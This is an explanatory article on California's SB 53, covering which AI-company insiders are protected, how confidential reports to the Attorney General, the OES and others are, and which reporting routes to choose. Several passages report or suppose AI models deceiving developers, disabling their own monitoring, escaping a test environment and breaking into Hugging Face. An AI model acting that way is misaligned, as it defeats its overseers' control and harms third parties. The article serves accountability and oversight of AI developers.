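# How confidential are AI insiders' reports to California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services?

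## Who can report, to which office, and what must be kept from whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law lets people report dangers from an AI model or the company building it to two state offices. Certain employees of AI companies can report to the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, with legal protection against retaliation. Anyone can report a serious incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

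Who finds out about a report to either office depends partly on the reporter's legal category, because SB 53's secrecy rules cover only some kinds of report.

### What SB 53 requires, and what the two offices do

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The final text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send OES a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new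 model, must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

It is unclear which companies meet these thresholds. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news outlet, gave Google and OpenAI as examples. Based on public information as of January 26, 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. The list has probably grown since. But the reports that SB 53 requires with each model do not have to state computing power, so an employee may not be sure whether the law covers her employer.

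The Attorney General receives insiders' reports and is the only official who can sue a large developer for breaking the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. (The statute most naturally means California's Attorney General, since it lists "a federal authority" separately and has the Attorney General report to the state Legislature, though one critic wondered whether it might mean the federal one.) OES runs the incident reporting system. It must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Neither office has much power over a danger that breaks no rule. The Institute for Law & AI found that OES lacks clear authority to make a company change its behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in without a legal violation.

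### Covered employees and the two grounds for a report

SB 53's own whistleblower protection belongs to "covered employees", whom it defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and harm results;
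- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The statute contains two versions of this list. The version that governs reports to OES covers only frontier models, and it counts a theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The Labor Code version, which determines who is a covered employee, covers any general-purpose model and also counts damage to property. The Institute for Law & AI observed that a broad reading of the Labor Code version could include anyone who works on information security, since a theft of weights is a loss of property for the company. A narrow reading might include only the safety team, or only the part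 of it that deals with catastrophic risk. No court has decided which reading is correct. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered.

A covered employee is protected when reporting either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger" (the danger ground) or that the developer has violated SB 53 (the violation ground).

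The danger ground covers only catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity of the federal government and falls in the company's share price do not count.

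The reporter needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, but she does not have to be right. She must also report to one of the listed recipients: the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and OES are not on the list.

Suppose an engineer at a large developer tests whether models can switch off their own monitoring. She discovers that the company's published risk summary describes a test that nobody ran. She is a covered employee on any reading of SB 53, and the law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she can report this as a violation.

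Suppose a colleague tells an account manager at the same company that a new model has helped a tester through the hard steps of making a nerve agent. The account manager is not a covered employee, because he sells subscriptions and does not assess or manage the risk of incidents. An older and more general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects him if he reasonably believes that the company has broken the law, including SB 53 itself, and tells a government agency. If he can report only a danger and not a violation, neither law protects him.

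| Who reports | Danger from a catastrophic risk | Violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | SB 53 protects | SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect |
| Any other employee | Neither law protects | Section 1102.5 protects |
| Contractor or outside auditor | Neither law protects | Neither law protects |

The bottom row might not apply to a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract, since he might persuade a court that he is an employee.

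Whether an employee is covered affects the confidentiality of a report as well as protection from retaliation. SB 53 exempts a "covered employee report" from public records requests. On its face, that phrase does not include a letter from the account manager to the Attorney General, even though section 1102.5 protects him from retaliation for sending it.

### How the final amendments narrowed the law

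Earlier versions of the bill were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described one in 2025 as protecting "employees and contractors". According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, and the decisive changes came between September 2 and September 5, 2025, in the last weeks before passage. The committee listed these changes in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a September 11 hearing. Legislators had removed contractors, so outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) lost their protection. They had also narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

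Several early supporters objected. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the broadest scope always best protects whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that the bill ended up covering only certain people in certain parts of a company, reporting only certain threats. The Public Press noted that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The expert panel that Newsom convened recommended covering them.

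A covered employee may report a false statement in a published framework before anyone is harmed. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe," which is much less than proof. The list of incidents, which requires actual injury, determines who is covered but does not limit what a covered employee may report. Some of the criticism overstates these limits. The Public Press wrote that protection applies only once someone has been hurt or when an employee predicts a catastrophe, and Rosenberg spoke of having to "demonstrably prove" the harm.

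Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, argued for a narrow law. He said that protecting too many people would steeply increase the number who might use the protection unfairly against companies. He added that the companies did not want whistleblowers to drag them "in public or in private". AI companies had also pressed the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about insiders revealing proprietary information. The Institute for Law & AI saw a different advantage in a narrow law, that the people responsible for incident risk are likely to be the best informed. The concern about publicity is hard to reconcile with the list of recipients, because SB 53 does not protect anyone for going to the press. The concern about trade secrets is stronger, although the law shields covered employees' reports from records requests.

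Narrowing the definition of "covered employee" also made it easier for a company to guess who wrote a covered employee report, because fewer people could have written it. Neither side seems to have raised this.

### Whether anything changed in 2026

Ten days before the legislative session ended on August 31, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that two of the company's models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without triggering any of the law's disclosure rules. An employee reporting that episode probably could not have complained of a missed incident report, and would have had to argue the danger ground instead. As Constantin describes it, OpenAI's request did not touch the whistleblower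 sections.

No amendment to SB 53 appears to have followed. The National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) covers the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached Newsom, none of which amends SB 53. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), a survey by the law firm WilmerHale, mentions no amendment either. The most closely related laws are SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent AI audits. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that SB 813 adds a new chapter to the Government Code and does not change SB 53's sections.

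SB 1159 would amend a section of the Public Records Act, the state law that lets anyone request government records, but it would not change any of SB 53's sections. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Governor on August 28, and neither survey lists it as signed or vetoed.

Both surveys cover only leading bills, so they could have missed a minor amendment in another bill. Checking the current version of a section before relying on it would catch any such change. Unless there was one, the text in force in December 2026 is the one Newsom signed in 2025, and it continues unchanged from January 1, 2027. From that date, the text requires the Attorney General and OES to produce annual reports. By then, the Department of Technology must also have recommended whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but its review does not include the definition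 of covered employee.

The law could also lose force without a vote by California's legislature. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the U.S. attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

### Four audiences, and two ways to withhold a name

A report that either office receives could reach four audiences, and a rule that keeps it from one may not keep it from the others.

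SB 53 exempts covered employee reports and incident reports to OES from the Public Records Act. The state can therefore refuse requests for them from journalists, competitors or anyone else, but the exemption does not by itself forbid disclosure.

Either office may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It must first "strongly consider" a list of risks that covers trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security but does not include risk to the person who made the report.

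Courts can order people and agencies to hand over documents in a lawsuit. A person or agency that wants to withhold a report needs a privilege, a rule of evidence that permits secrecy in legal proceedings, and SB 53 does not create one.

Most insiders fear that their employer will learn of their report. SB 53 does not forbid either office from contacting a developer about a report, and an investigation may be impossible without doing so. The clearest promise of confidentiality is in an older law on the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential, but only during the initial review. An employer can also work out who wrote a report from its contents, even if the state does not reveal the author's identity.

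Reporters depend on these rules more when their reports are confidential than when they are anonymous. An anonymous report, such as an unsigned letter with no return address, never gives the office the reporter's name, so neither a subpoena nor a careless official can reveal it from the file. With a confidential report, such as a signed letter, the office knows the name but withholds it, so the reporter relies on the office's discretion and on its legal power to refuse each of the four audiences.

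SB 53 promises less anonymity and confidentiality than its vocabulary suggests. It requires an anonymous reporting channel only inside large developers, where covered employees can raise concerns with the company. It uses "confidentially" for the risk summaries that developers send to OES. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, noted that the statute mentions covered employees' confidentiality only once, where it bars the Attorney General from compromising it in the annual report. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which leads to the state's reporting portal, invites members of the public as well as developers to "confidentially submit" incident reports. The statute orders OES to restrict access to reports about the internal use of models, but not to other incident reports from the public.

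## Choosing where to send a report

An insider can write to the Attorney General, call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, file an incident report with OES, go to a federal authority, or use the company's own anonymous process. For most insiders, the hotline is the best place to start. It is the only route to either state office where officials must by law keep the reporter's identity confidential, although that duty covers only an early stage. OES has a dedicated online portal, but SB 53 does not protect an employee for using it.

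### Writing to the Attorney General

Anyone can write to the Attorney General. A covered employee who does so has the full protection of section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, whether she reports a danger or a violation. The section, printed in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), bars developers from retaliating against her. It also forbids any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents the disclosure, so a nondisclosure agreement cannot lawfully stop her from reporting.

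If the company fires her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. She can also ask a court for a temporary order against the company. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyer's fees.

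SB 53 does not set out what a covered employee's report must contain or how the Attorney General should receive it. The office does not appear to have published a form or a page for these reports. The office came closest at the end of September 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) invited anyone with information about that incident or similar ones to contact oag.ca.gov/report, but did not mention SB 53, protection from retaliation or confidentiality.

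That address probably leads to the office's general system for complaints about businesses, which suits an AI insider badly. The California Department of Justice's online form, *Consumer Complaint Against A Business/Company*, accepts PDF, Word and Excel files smaller than 4 MB, but the office tells senders not to put personal or confidential information in them, and almost any document that proves a violation of SB 53 will be confidential. The form goes to the Public Inquiry Unit, which handles complaints from the general public. On the confirmation page, the department warns of delays caused by high volume and refers people with information about a crime to their local police.

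Insiders can also report by mail. The paper version of the form, the California Department of Justice's *Consumer Complaint Against a Business/Corporation* (2021), gives the unit's address as P.O. Box 944255, Sacramento, CA 94244-2550. Under the form's privacy notice, the department's *Information Collection, Use and Access*, providing personal information is voluntary, so an unsigned letter is acceptable, though the office cannot write back to ask questions. The notice on the office's *General Contact Form* lists other government agencies among the possible recipients of what people send, where state or federal law requires it.

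SB 53 exempts a covered employee's letter from public records disclosure, but it does not require the Attorney General to keep her name from other officials or from the company while he investigates.

The Attorney General's main advantage is that he can act on a report. He is the only official who can sue under SB 53, and he showed he was willing to sue an AI company in November 2026, when he took OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face attack. He alleged a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on SB 53, so an insider's evidence may be useful to the office even if it does not fit SB 53's definitions.

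### Calling the whistleblower hotline

The hotline is older than SB 53 and covers every industry. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires the Attorney General to take calls from "persons" who have information about possible violations of state or federal law, or about a company's breach of its duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. The caller does not have to be an employee, so a contractor can use the line. SB 53 also lets covered employees use it for their reports, including reports of dangers that don't involve a violation of law.

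The whistleblower hotline's number is 1-800-952-5225, according to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations. The Public Inquiry Unit's 2021 complaint form lists the same number as its general toll-free line, available only within California. A caller may therefore reach someone who mostly deals with consumer complaints. She should begin by saying she is calling the whistleblower hotline under section 1102.7, because her claim to confidentiality depends on it.

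During "the initial review of a call", officials must keep secret what the caller discloses, including her identity and her employer's name. An official who phoned the company to ask about her allegation would probably breach this duty, even without naming her, because the question would reveal what she had disclosed.

Section 1102.7 does not define "initial review" or set a number of days for it. The preceding subdivision requires the Attorney General to refer calls to the appropriate government authority "for review and possible investigation". Since the legislature treated review and investigation as separate steps, the most natural reading is that the initial review ends when an agency decides whether to investigate. On that reading, the section's duty of confidentiality ends just as officials become likely to contact the company.

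The Attorney General must refer calls, and the statute does not require him to ask the caller first or tell her where her information has gone. The duty of confidence binds the Attorney General "or appropriate government agency", which could mean two things for a call that moves between offices:

- Each agency that receives the call carries out its own initial review and must keep the call confidential during it.
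- There is only one initial review, and the duty ends once the Attorney General has finished it and passed the call on.

The first reading fits the text better, because the referral is itself "for review". It would bind OES or another California agency, but probably not a federal agency, since a state legislature generally cannot tell federal officials how to handle their files. A caller can ask the Attorney General not to share her information with federal agencies, but the statute does not require the Attorney General to agree.

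It is also unclear whether the confidentiality duty applies when a covered employee reports only a danger. Section 1102.7 protects calls "received pursuant to" its first subdivision, which describes calls about violations of law and breaches of corporate duty. SB 53 opened the hotline to reports of danger without amending that section. A court would probably still extend the protection, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally and there is little reason to open a confidential hotline to people and then deny them confidentiality. A caller who honestly suspects both a violation and a danger can avoid the question by describing the violation first.

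The section refers only to calls, so a letter or web form that an insider sends without calling does not clearly qualify. An insider with documents could call first, ask how to send them, and then argue that she disclosed them "through the whistleblower hotline".

The external channels give no right to remain anonymous, and no confidentiality requirement covers letters to the Attorney General. The hotline does have some confidentiality requirements, so the Institute for Law & AI's analysis goes too far in saying that the external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality.

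Calling the hotline does not itself protect anyone from retaliation. Covered employees are protected because section 1107.1 lists the Attorney General as a recipient of their reports. Other employees rely on section 1102.5, which covers only reports of violations. Contractors get confidentiality during the initial review but no protection from retaliation if the company works out who called.

### Filing an incident report with OES

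SB 53 lists four things that OES's mechanism for incident reports must include:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

The list does not include the reporter's name or employer. It also has no place for a danger that has not yet led to an incident, or for a false statement in a company's safety framework. A report of either should go to the Attorney General.

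At the end of January 2026, four weeks after the law took effect, the lawyers Gray and Noveroske wrote that OES had not yet released an official system and was listing interim contact details on its website. By May, OES had a portal. In August, the page that leads to it, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, had the same instructions. The page provides a link and a QR code to a "secure" portal without explaining what makes it secure, whether OES encrypts the reports it stores, who reads them, or whether a reporter can withhold her name. It has no advice for employees and no warning about retaliation.

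The page's invitation to report "confidentially" has little legal support. Besides the public records exemption, which covers incident reports from anyone, SB 53 requires OES to limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. That requirement appears next to the rule on developers' own risk summaries, so OES could read it as covering only those. But its wording is broader, and OES asks every reporter whether the incident was associated with internal use. A reporter who answers yes could reasonably argue that OES must also restrict access to her report.

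The greater risk for an employee is retaliation. Section 1107.1(a) does not list OES as a protected recipient, so an insider who writes only to OES must rely on section 1102.5 for protection, even if she heads the company's safety team.

The Institute for Law & AI called this separation "perhaps unusual". A covered employee can largely avoid the problem by reporting to the Attorney General at the same time. If the company then punished her, she would only need to show that her report to the Attorney General contributed to its decision.

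### What section 1102.5 requires

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, covers almost every private and public employer in the state and reports about almost any law, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide by an employment lawyer. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts fall under California law, so a remote worker in another state should check her contract first.

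The section covers disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency", which includes OES. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation, so a frightening but lawful event does not qualify on its own.

This condition is a problem for incident reports because a critical safety incident is not in itself a violation of SB 53, though a company's failure to report one is. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control on March 1 and injures someone, and the company discovers this the same day. The company normally has until March 16 to tell OES. An employee who writes to OES on March 4 is describing an incident but not necessarily a violation. If he writes on March 20, with good reason to think that the company has not reported the incident, he is describing a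 violation.

He may be protected earlier if the incident breaks another law, as hacking into someone else's computers might. He may also be if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, since the company then has only 24 hours to inform a suitable authority. The Institute for Law & AI thinks employees can usually rely on this shorter deadline only if some harm has already happened and more is imminent.

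An employee may have no way to know whether the company has reported an incident, because incident reports are not public. The institute saw this as useful in one respect, since it gives a company that wants to avoid needless complaints to the state a reason to tell its staff when it files a report. If the company says nothing, the employee needs some other basis for believing that it has not reported, such as a manager's remark that the lawyers decided against it.

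Section 1102.5 also leaves more room than section 1107.1 for disputes about secrets. The employment lawyer Smith (2026) explains that it does not override lawyer-client or doctor-patient privilege. An archived guide for employees, *Who is a "Whistleblower"?*, warns that California law does not protect private-sector employees whose disclosures reveal a trade secret. Section 1107.1 contains no such exception, so a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General is in a stronger legal position if her evidence includes details of how a model works. Anyone relying on section 1102.5 should describe the violation without technical details that the state does not need.

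The text of section 1102.5 in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* forbids an employer's "rule, regulation, or policy" against disclosure but does not mention contracts. SB 53 forbids contracts that would prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected under section 1102.5. Other employees would have to argue that a nondisclosure agreement amounts to a rule or policy.

An employer that breaks section 1102.5 may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. It also faces a civil fine of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to the Shouse Law Group, a California law firm. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that $10,000 would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, but thinks the employee's own lawsuit might.

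### Going to a federal authority

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger or a violation to "a federal authority" but does not define the phrase. The Institute for Law & AI reads it broadly but warns that it may not include members of Congress. An insider who wants to brief a senator should get legal advice before assuming that section 1107.1 applies.

In early 2026 the institute found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. By the autumn at least one federal agency had become a plausible recipient for reports. On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, told Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CNA's *California AG bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, which carried the story, described this as the first official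 U.S. enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. The FTC's concern is danger to consumers, so it may be more interested in a model that breaks into other people's systems than in one that could help to make a weapon.

SB 53 does not make an insider's report to a federal agency confidential. Its public records exemption applies to California's Public Records Act, which does not govern federal files. Federal law and the agency's own procedures determine what it asks for and what it keeps secret, so an insider needs to check both before writing. Employees whom SB 53 does not cover can still rely on section 1102.5 if they report a violation, because that section also covers violations of federal law.

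Other governments are riskier choices for someone employed in California. New York's Attorney General has invited AI workers to file confidential complaints, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reported that the European Union's AI Office had opened a whistleblowing channel. Section 1107.1 lists neither office. The phrase "a government or law enforcement agency" in section 1102.5 might include New York's Attorney General, but it is less likely to include a European agency.

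### Using the company's own anonymous process

SB 53 requires large developers to provide a "reasonable" anonymous reporting process but does not define "reasonable". Employees do not have to use this process before reporting to the state.

A developer's internal anonymous reporting process has a lower threshold than a protected report. A covered employee may use it if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for her belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee could therefore use the process properly, lose her anonymity, suffer retaliation, and have no claim under section 1107.1. Before she submits anything, she should privately note what she saw and why it worried her, without copying company files.

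The company must send the insider a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response. This requires a channel that can carry messages back to someone whose name the company does not know. At least once every three months, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This duty does not apply to an officer or director she has accused, but the wording does not forbid the company to show that person her report.

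The institute thought companies could probably identify many of the people who use the process, and noted that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying. The law also does not require a confidentiality policy. The company's own lawyers, who represent the company and not the employee, could run the process and still call it reasonable.

It is less clear whether other employees can use the process. SB 53 does not require companies to let them, but if a company does, section 1102.5 should protect them when they report a violation, because it covers disclosures to a colleague with authority to investigate.

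The notice rules may help an employee learn whether she is covered. A developer can inform covered employees of their rights by displaying a notice at work, which doesn't show who is covered, or by sending them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. If only some staff receive the written notice, receiving it is good evidence that the company considers the recipient covered, so it is worth keeping a copy.

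### What the two state offices have not provided

As of December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have a dedicated form, a secure way to upload documents, or a published encryption key for SB 53 reports. His office has not explained when the hotline's "initial review" ends or whether it treats written reports as confidentially as calls. OES has a portal but has published no guidance for employees, who could easily think the word "confidentially" means the law protects them from their employer.

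New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, went further in 2026. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* reports that she issued an industry-wide alert and opened a secure, confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. She did this before New York's frontier AI law took effect. California could build a similar portal without amending SB 53.

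In a survey of employees at frontier AI companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Transformer reported, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The survey measured expectations, and it came before the Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI. But in November 2026 *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), listed how to triage information about AI incidents among the choices California still faces as it puts the law into practice.

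The form on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page is for comments on SB 53's definitions, though it is easy to mistake for a reporting channel. The department asks people not to include confidential information and directs anyone reporting an incident to OES's portal.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who may use it | What it asks for | Secrecy the law promises | Protection from retaliation |
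|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or web form to the Attorney General | Anyone | No SB 53 form; the general form is for complaints about businesses | Public records exemption for covered employees' reports | Covered employees: danger or violation. Other employees: violation only |
| Attorney General's hotline | Anyone who knows of a possible violation; covered employees can also report a danger | A phone call | Confidentiality during the "initial review", probably including review by another state agency | Same as for a letter |
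| OES portal | Anyone | Date, reasons, description, and any link to internal use | Public records exemption; perhaps limited access within OES | All employees: violation only, under section 1102.5 |
| Federal authority | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | None under SB 53 | Same as for a letter |
| Company's anonymous process | Covered employees of large developers; others if the company allows it | A good-faith belief in a danger or violation | Anonymous submission, but no ban on trying to identify the reporter | Covered employees: danger or violation, with reasonable cause. Other employees: violation only |

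Contractors have no protection from retaliation on any of these routes.

A covered safety evaluator at a large developer tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The company promised in its published framework to run such a test before staff use a model widely. She learns that managers skipped the test for a model that hundreds of colleagues now use, and her own trial suggests that the model could attack a power grid without human direction.

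She is a covered employee with both a violation and a danger to report. Nothing yet counts as a critical safety incident, so OES is the wrong office. She should call the hotline from her own phone and describe the broken promise before the danger, so that her call clearly falls within section 1102.7. She should then ask how to send documents, rather than upload them through the consumer complaint form. If nobody responds, she can write to the Attorney General and keep her protection under section 1107.1. She could also use the company's process, but the company would then know that someone had objected, perhaps before the state had looked at the evidence.

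**A software engineer who is not covered.** An engineer who maintains the same company's billing system finds a report in a shared folder. It describes a model that deceived staff and disabled its own monitoring during ordinary work. According to the report, this greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe. The company discovered the problem 20 days ago, and a note in the file records a decision not to tell OES.

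The missed deadline is a violation, so section 1102.5 protects him if he reports it to either state office. The hotline offers him confidentiality during the initial review. A letter to the Attorney General is a weaker choice because SB 53's public records exemption covers reports from covered employees, and he is not one. An incident report to OES is exempt no matter who sends it. He could reasonably call the hotline first and then use the portal. Both reports should state that the company appears to have missed its 15-day deadline, since his protection depends on reporting a violation. They should also leave out any technical detail that the company could call a trade secret.

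If he had found the file on the fifth day and the model had violated no other law, he would have had no violation to report, and section 1102.5 would not have protected him. He could have waited for the deadline to pass, or told a colleague on the safety team, who could have reported the danger to the Attorney General immediately.

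## Deciding whether to give a name, and what an anonymous tip can start

An unsigned letter can start a state investigation. The Attorney General can demand documents from an AI company without knowing who wrote the letter, and even without evidence that the company has broken the law. He can also take no action, which is more likely if he cannot ask the author questions. An insider who withholds her name makes it harder for the state to use what she knows, and harder to prove retaliation if the company identifies her anyway.

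### The power to demand documents

The Attorney General's power to investigate comes from general state law that isn't specific to AI. California's *Government Code section 11180* lets "the head of each department" investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, and the Attorney General heads the Department of Justice. During an investigation, *Government Code section 11181* lets him hear complaints, inspect and copy a company's records, send it written questions and issue subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents or to testify. Neither section requires a complaint, signed or unsigned, before an investigation.

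The leading California case arose from an investigation into whether concrete block makers had broken the state's competition laws. In December 1960 the Attorney General's office subpoenaed about fifteen months of documents from a manufacturer called Rocklite. Rocklite ignored the subpoena and two court orders that followed. A judge fined the company $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents.

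In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court canceled the punishment because the papers that the state delivered to Rocklite's staff lacked a notice that the law required. But the court upheld the power itself. The Attorney General did not have to file charges or open a formal hearing before demanding evidence. A subpoena for a company's records is valid if:

- the agency has the authority to make the inquiry;
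- the demand is "not too indefinite";
- the information is reasonably relevant.

The California court took this test from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had demanded that salt producers prove they were still obeying an earlier order about their pricing, though it had no evidence that they weren't. Two companies refused and called the demand a fishing expedition. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the demand, even assuming it was one. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to assure itself that it isn't.

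Neither case involved an anonymous tip. But if an agency can demand information out of its own curiosity, its demand is no weaker when an unsigned letter prompted it. The test depends on what the agency asks for, not on who prompted the request.

A court can refuse to enforce a subpoena that is too sweeping or has little to do with the matter under investigation. A company that finds a subpoena too broad must usually first ask the agency to narrow it, so a vague one can lead to a long negotiation. A tip is therefore more useful if it identifies the model, the test and the month, because the Attorney General's lawyers can then write a short subpoena that is hard for the company to resist.

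The Attorney General cannot punish a company for refusing a subpoena. He has to ask a court to order it to comply, and the company risks a fine or worse only if it disobeys that order. *Government Code section 11184* now requires him to serve subpoenas the same way as a summons, which should prevent the mistake in service that worked in Rocklite's favor.

The OpenAI case shows how much these powers can uncover. Bonta sued 47 days after serving his subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

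The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office does not know the full scope of the problem, because OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions". An insider could tell the office which incidents it doesn't know about or which records would settle a disputed point. The lawsuit is weaker evidence of what a tip can start, since it followed an incident that OpenAI itself had disclosed.

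### Why a search warrant needs more

A search warrant lets police enter a building and take what they find, so the legal standard for issuing one is much higher. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause, supported by an oath. Someone who sends an unsigned letter has not sworn to its contents, and a judge cannot assess the sender's honesty or how she knows what she claims.

Police therefore usually have to confirm an anonymous tip before they can rely on it. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police near Chicago received an anonymous letter that accused a married couple of dealing drugs and predicted how they would bring the next load from Florida. Investigators then watched the husband fly to Florida and start driving north, much as the letter had described. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the warrant, but the letter alone would not have been enough.

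This stricter rule matters little for most reports about AI companies. SB 53 carries only civil penalties, so an investigator looking into a broken safety promise would normally use a subpoena. Investigators might seek a warrant if an insider reported a crime, such as managers deliberately directing a model to break into a competitor's systems.

However, a subpoena alerts the company to the state's interest, and the documents the state requests will suggest what somebody reported. A search warrant can take a company by surprise.

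### No office has to act

Under SB 53, as LegiScan reproduces it, OES "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from members of the public. An employee who writes on her own behalf counts as a member of the public, whatever her job and whether or not she gives her name. OES could leave every report from the public unopened and still comply with the law.

OES also has little power to check what an insider tells it. SB 53 does not give it the power to demand documents. The general power to do so belongs to heads of departments, and it is unclear whether that includes the director of the Governor's emergency office. The Attorney General can ask other agencies for help, as section 11180.5 of the *2007 California Government Code* already allowed, so his lawyers could draw on technical staff at OES.

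The Attorney General has no deadline either. SB 53 does not require him to acknowledge an employee's report, investigate it or explain why he has not. He does have to refer hotline calls to a suitable agency, but that agency does not have to investigate. The annual summary of employee reports covers only those the Attorney General has "reviewed", which implies that some may go unread.

Large developers must send monthly updates to people who use their internal process, so an insider could hear regularly from the company she is accusing but never from the state.

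She also cannot enforce the law herself. If the Attorney General does nothing about a skipped safety test, no employee, competitor or member of the public can recover SB 53's penalty in his place. An employee can sue over retaliation, but not over the skipped test itself.

What happens to a tip therefore depends heavily on the Attorney General's priorities, and in late 2026 these favored insiders who report. Cheng (2026) reports in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that Bonta told a business conference on September 30 that his office was looking "very closely" at the two companies, and that he called the matter a top priority. The California Department of Justice also announced that it was monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California laws. A well-written tip about a large developer would probably get more attention now than at the start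 of the year, but another Attorney General could have different priorities.

### What a name adds

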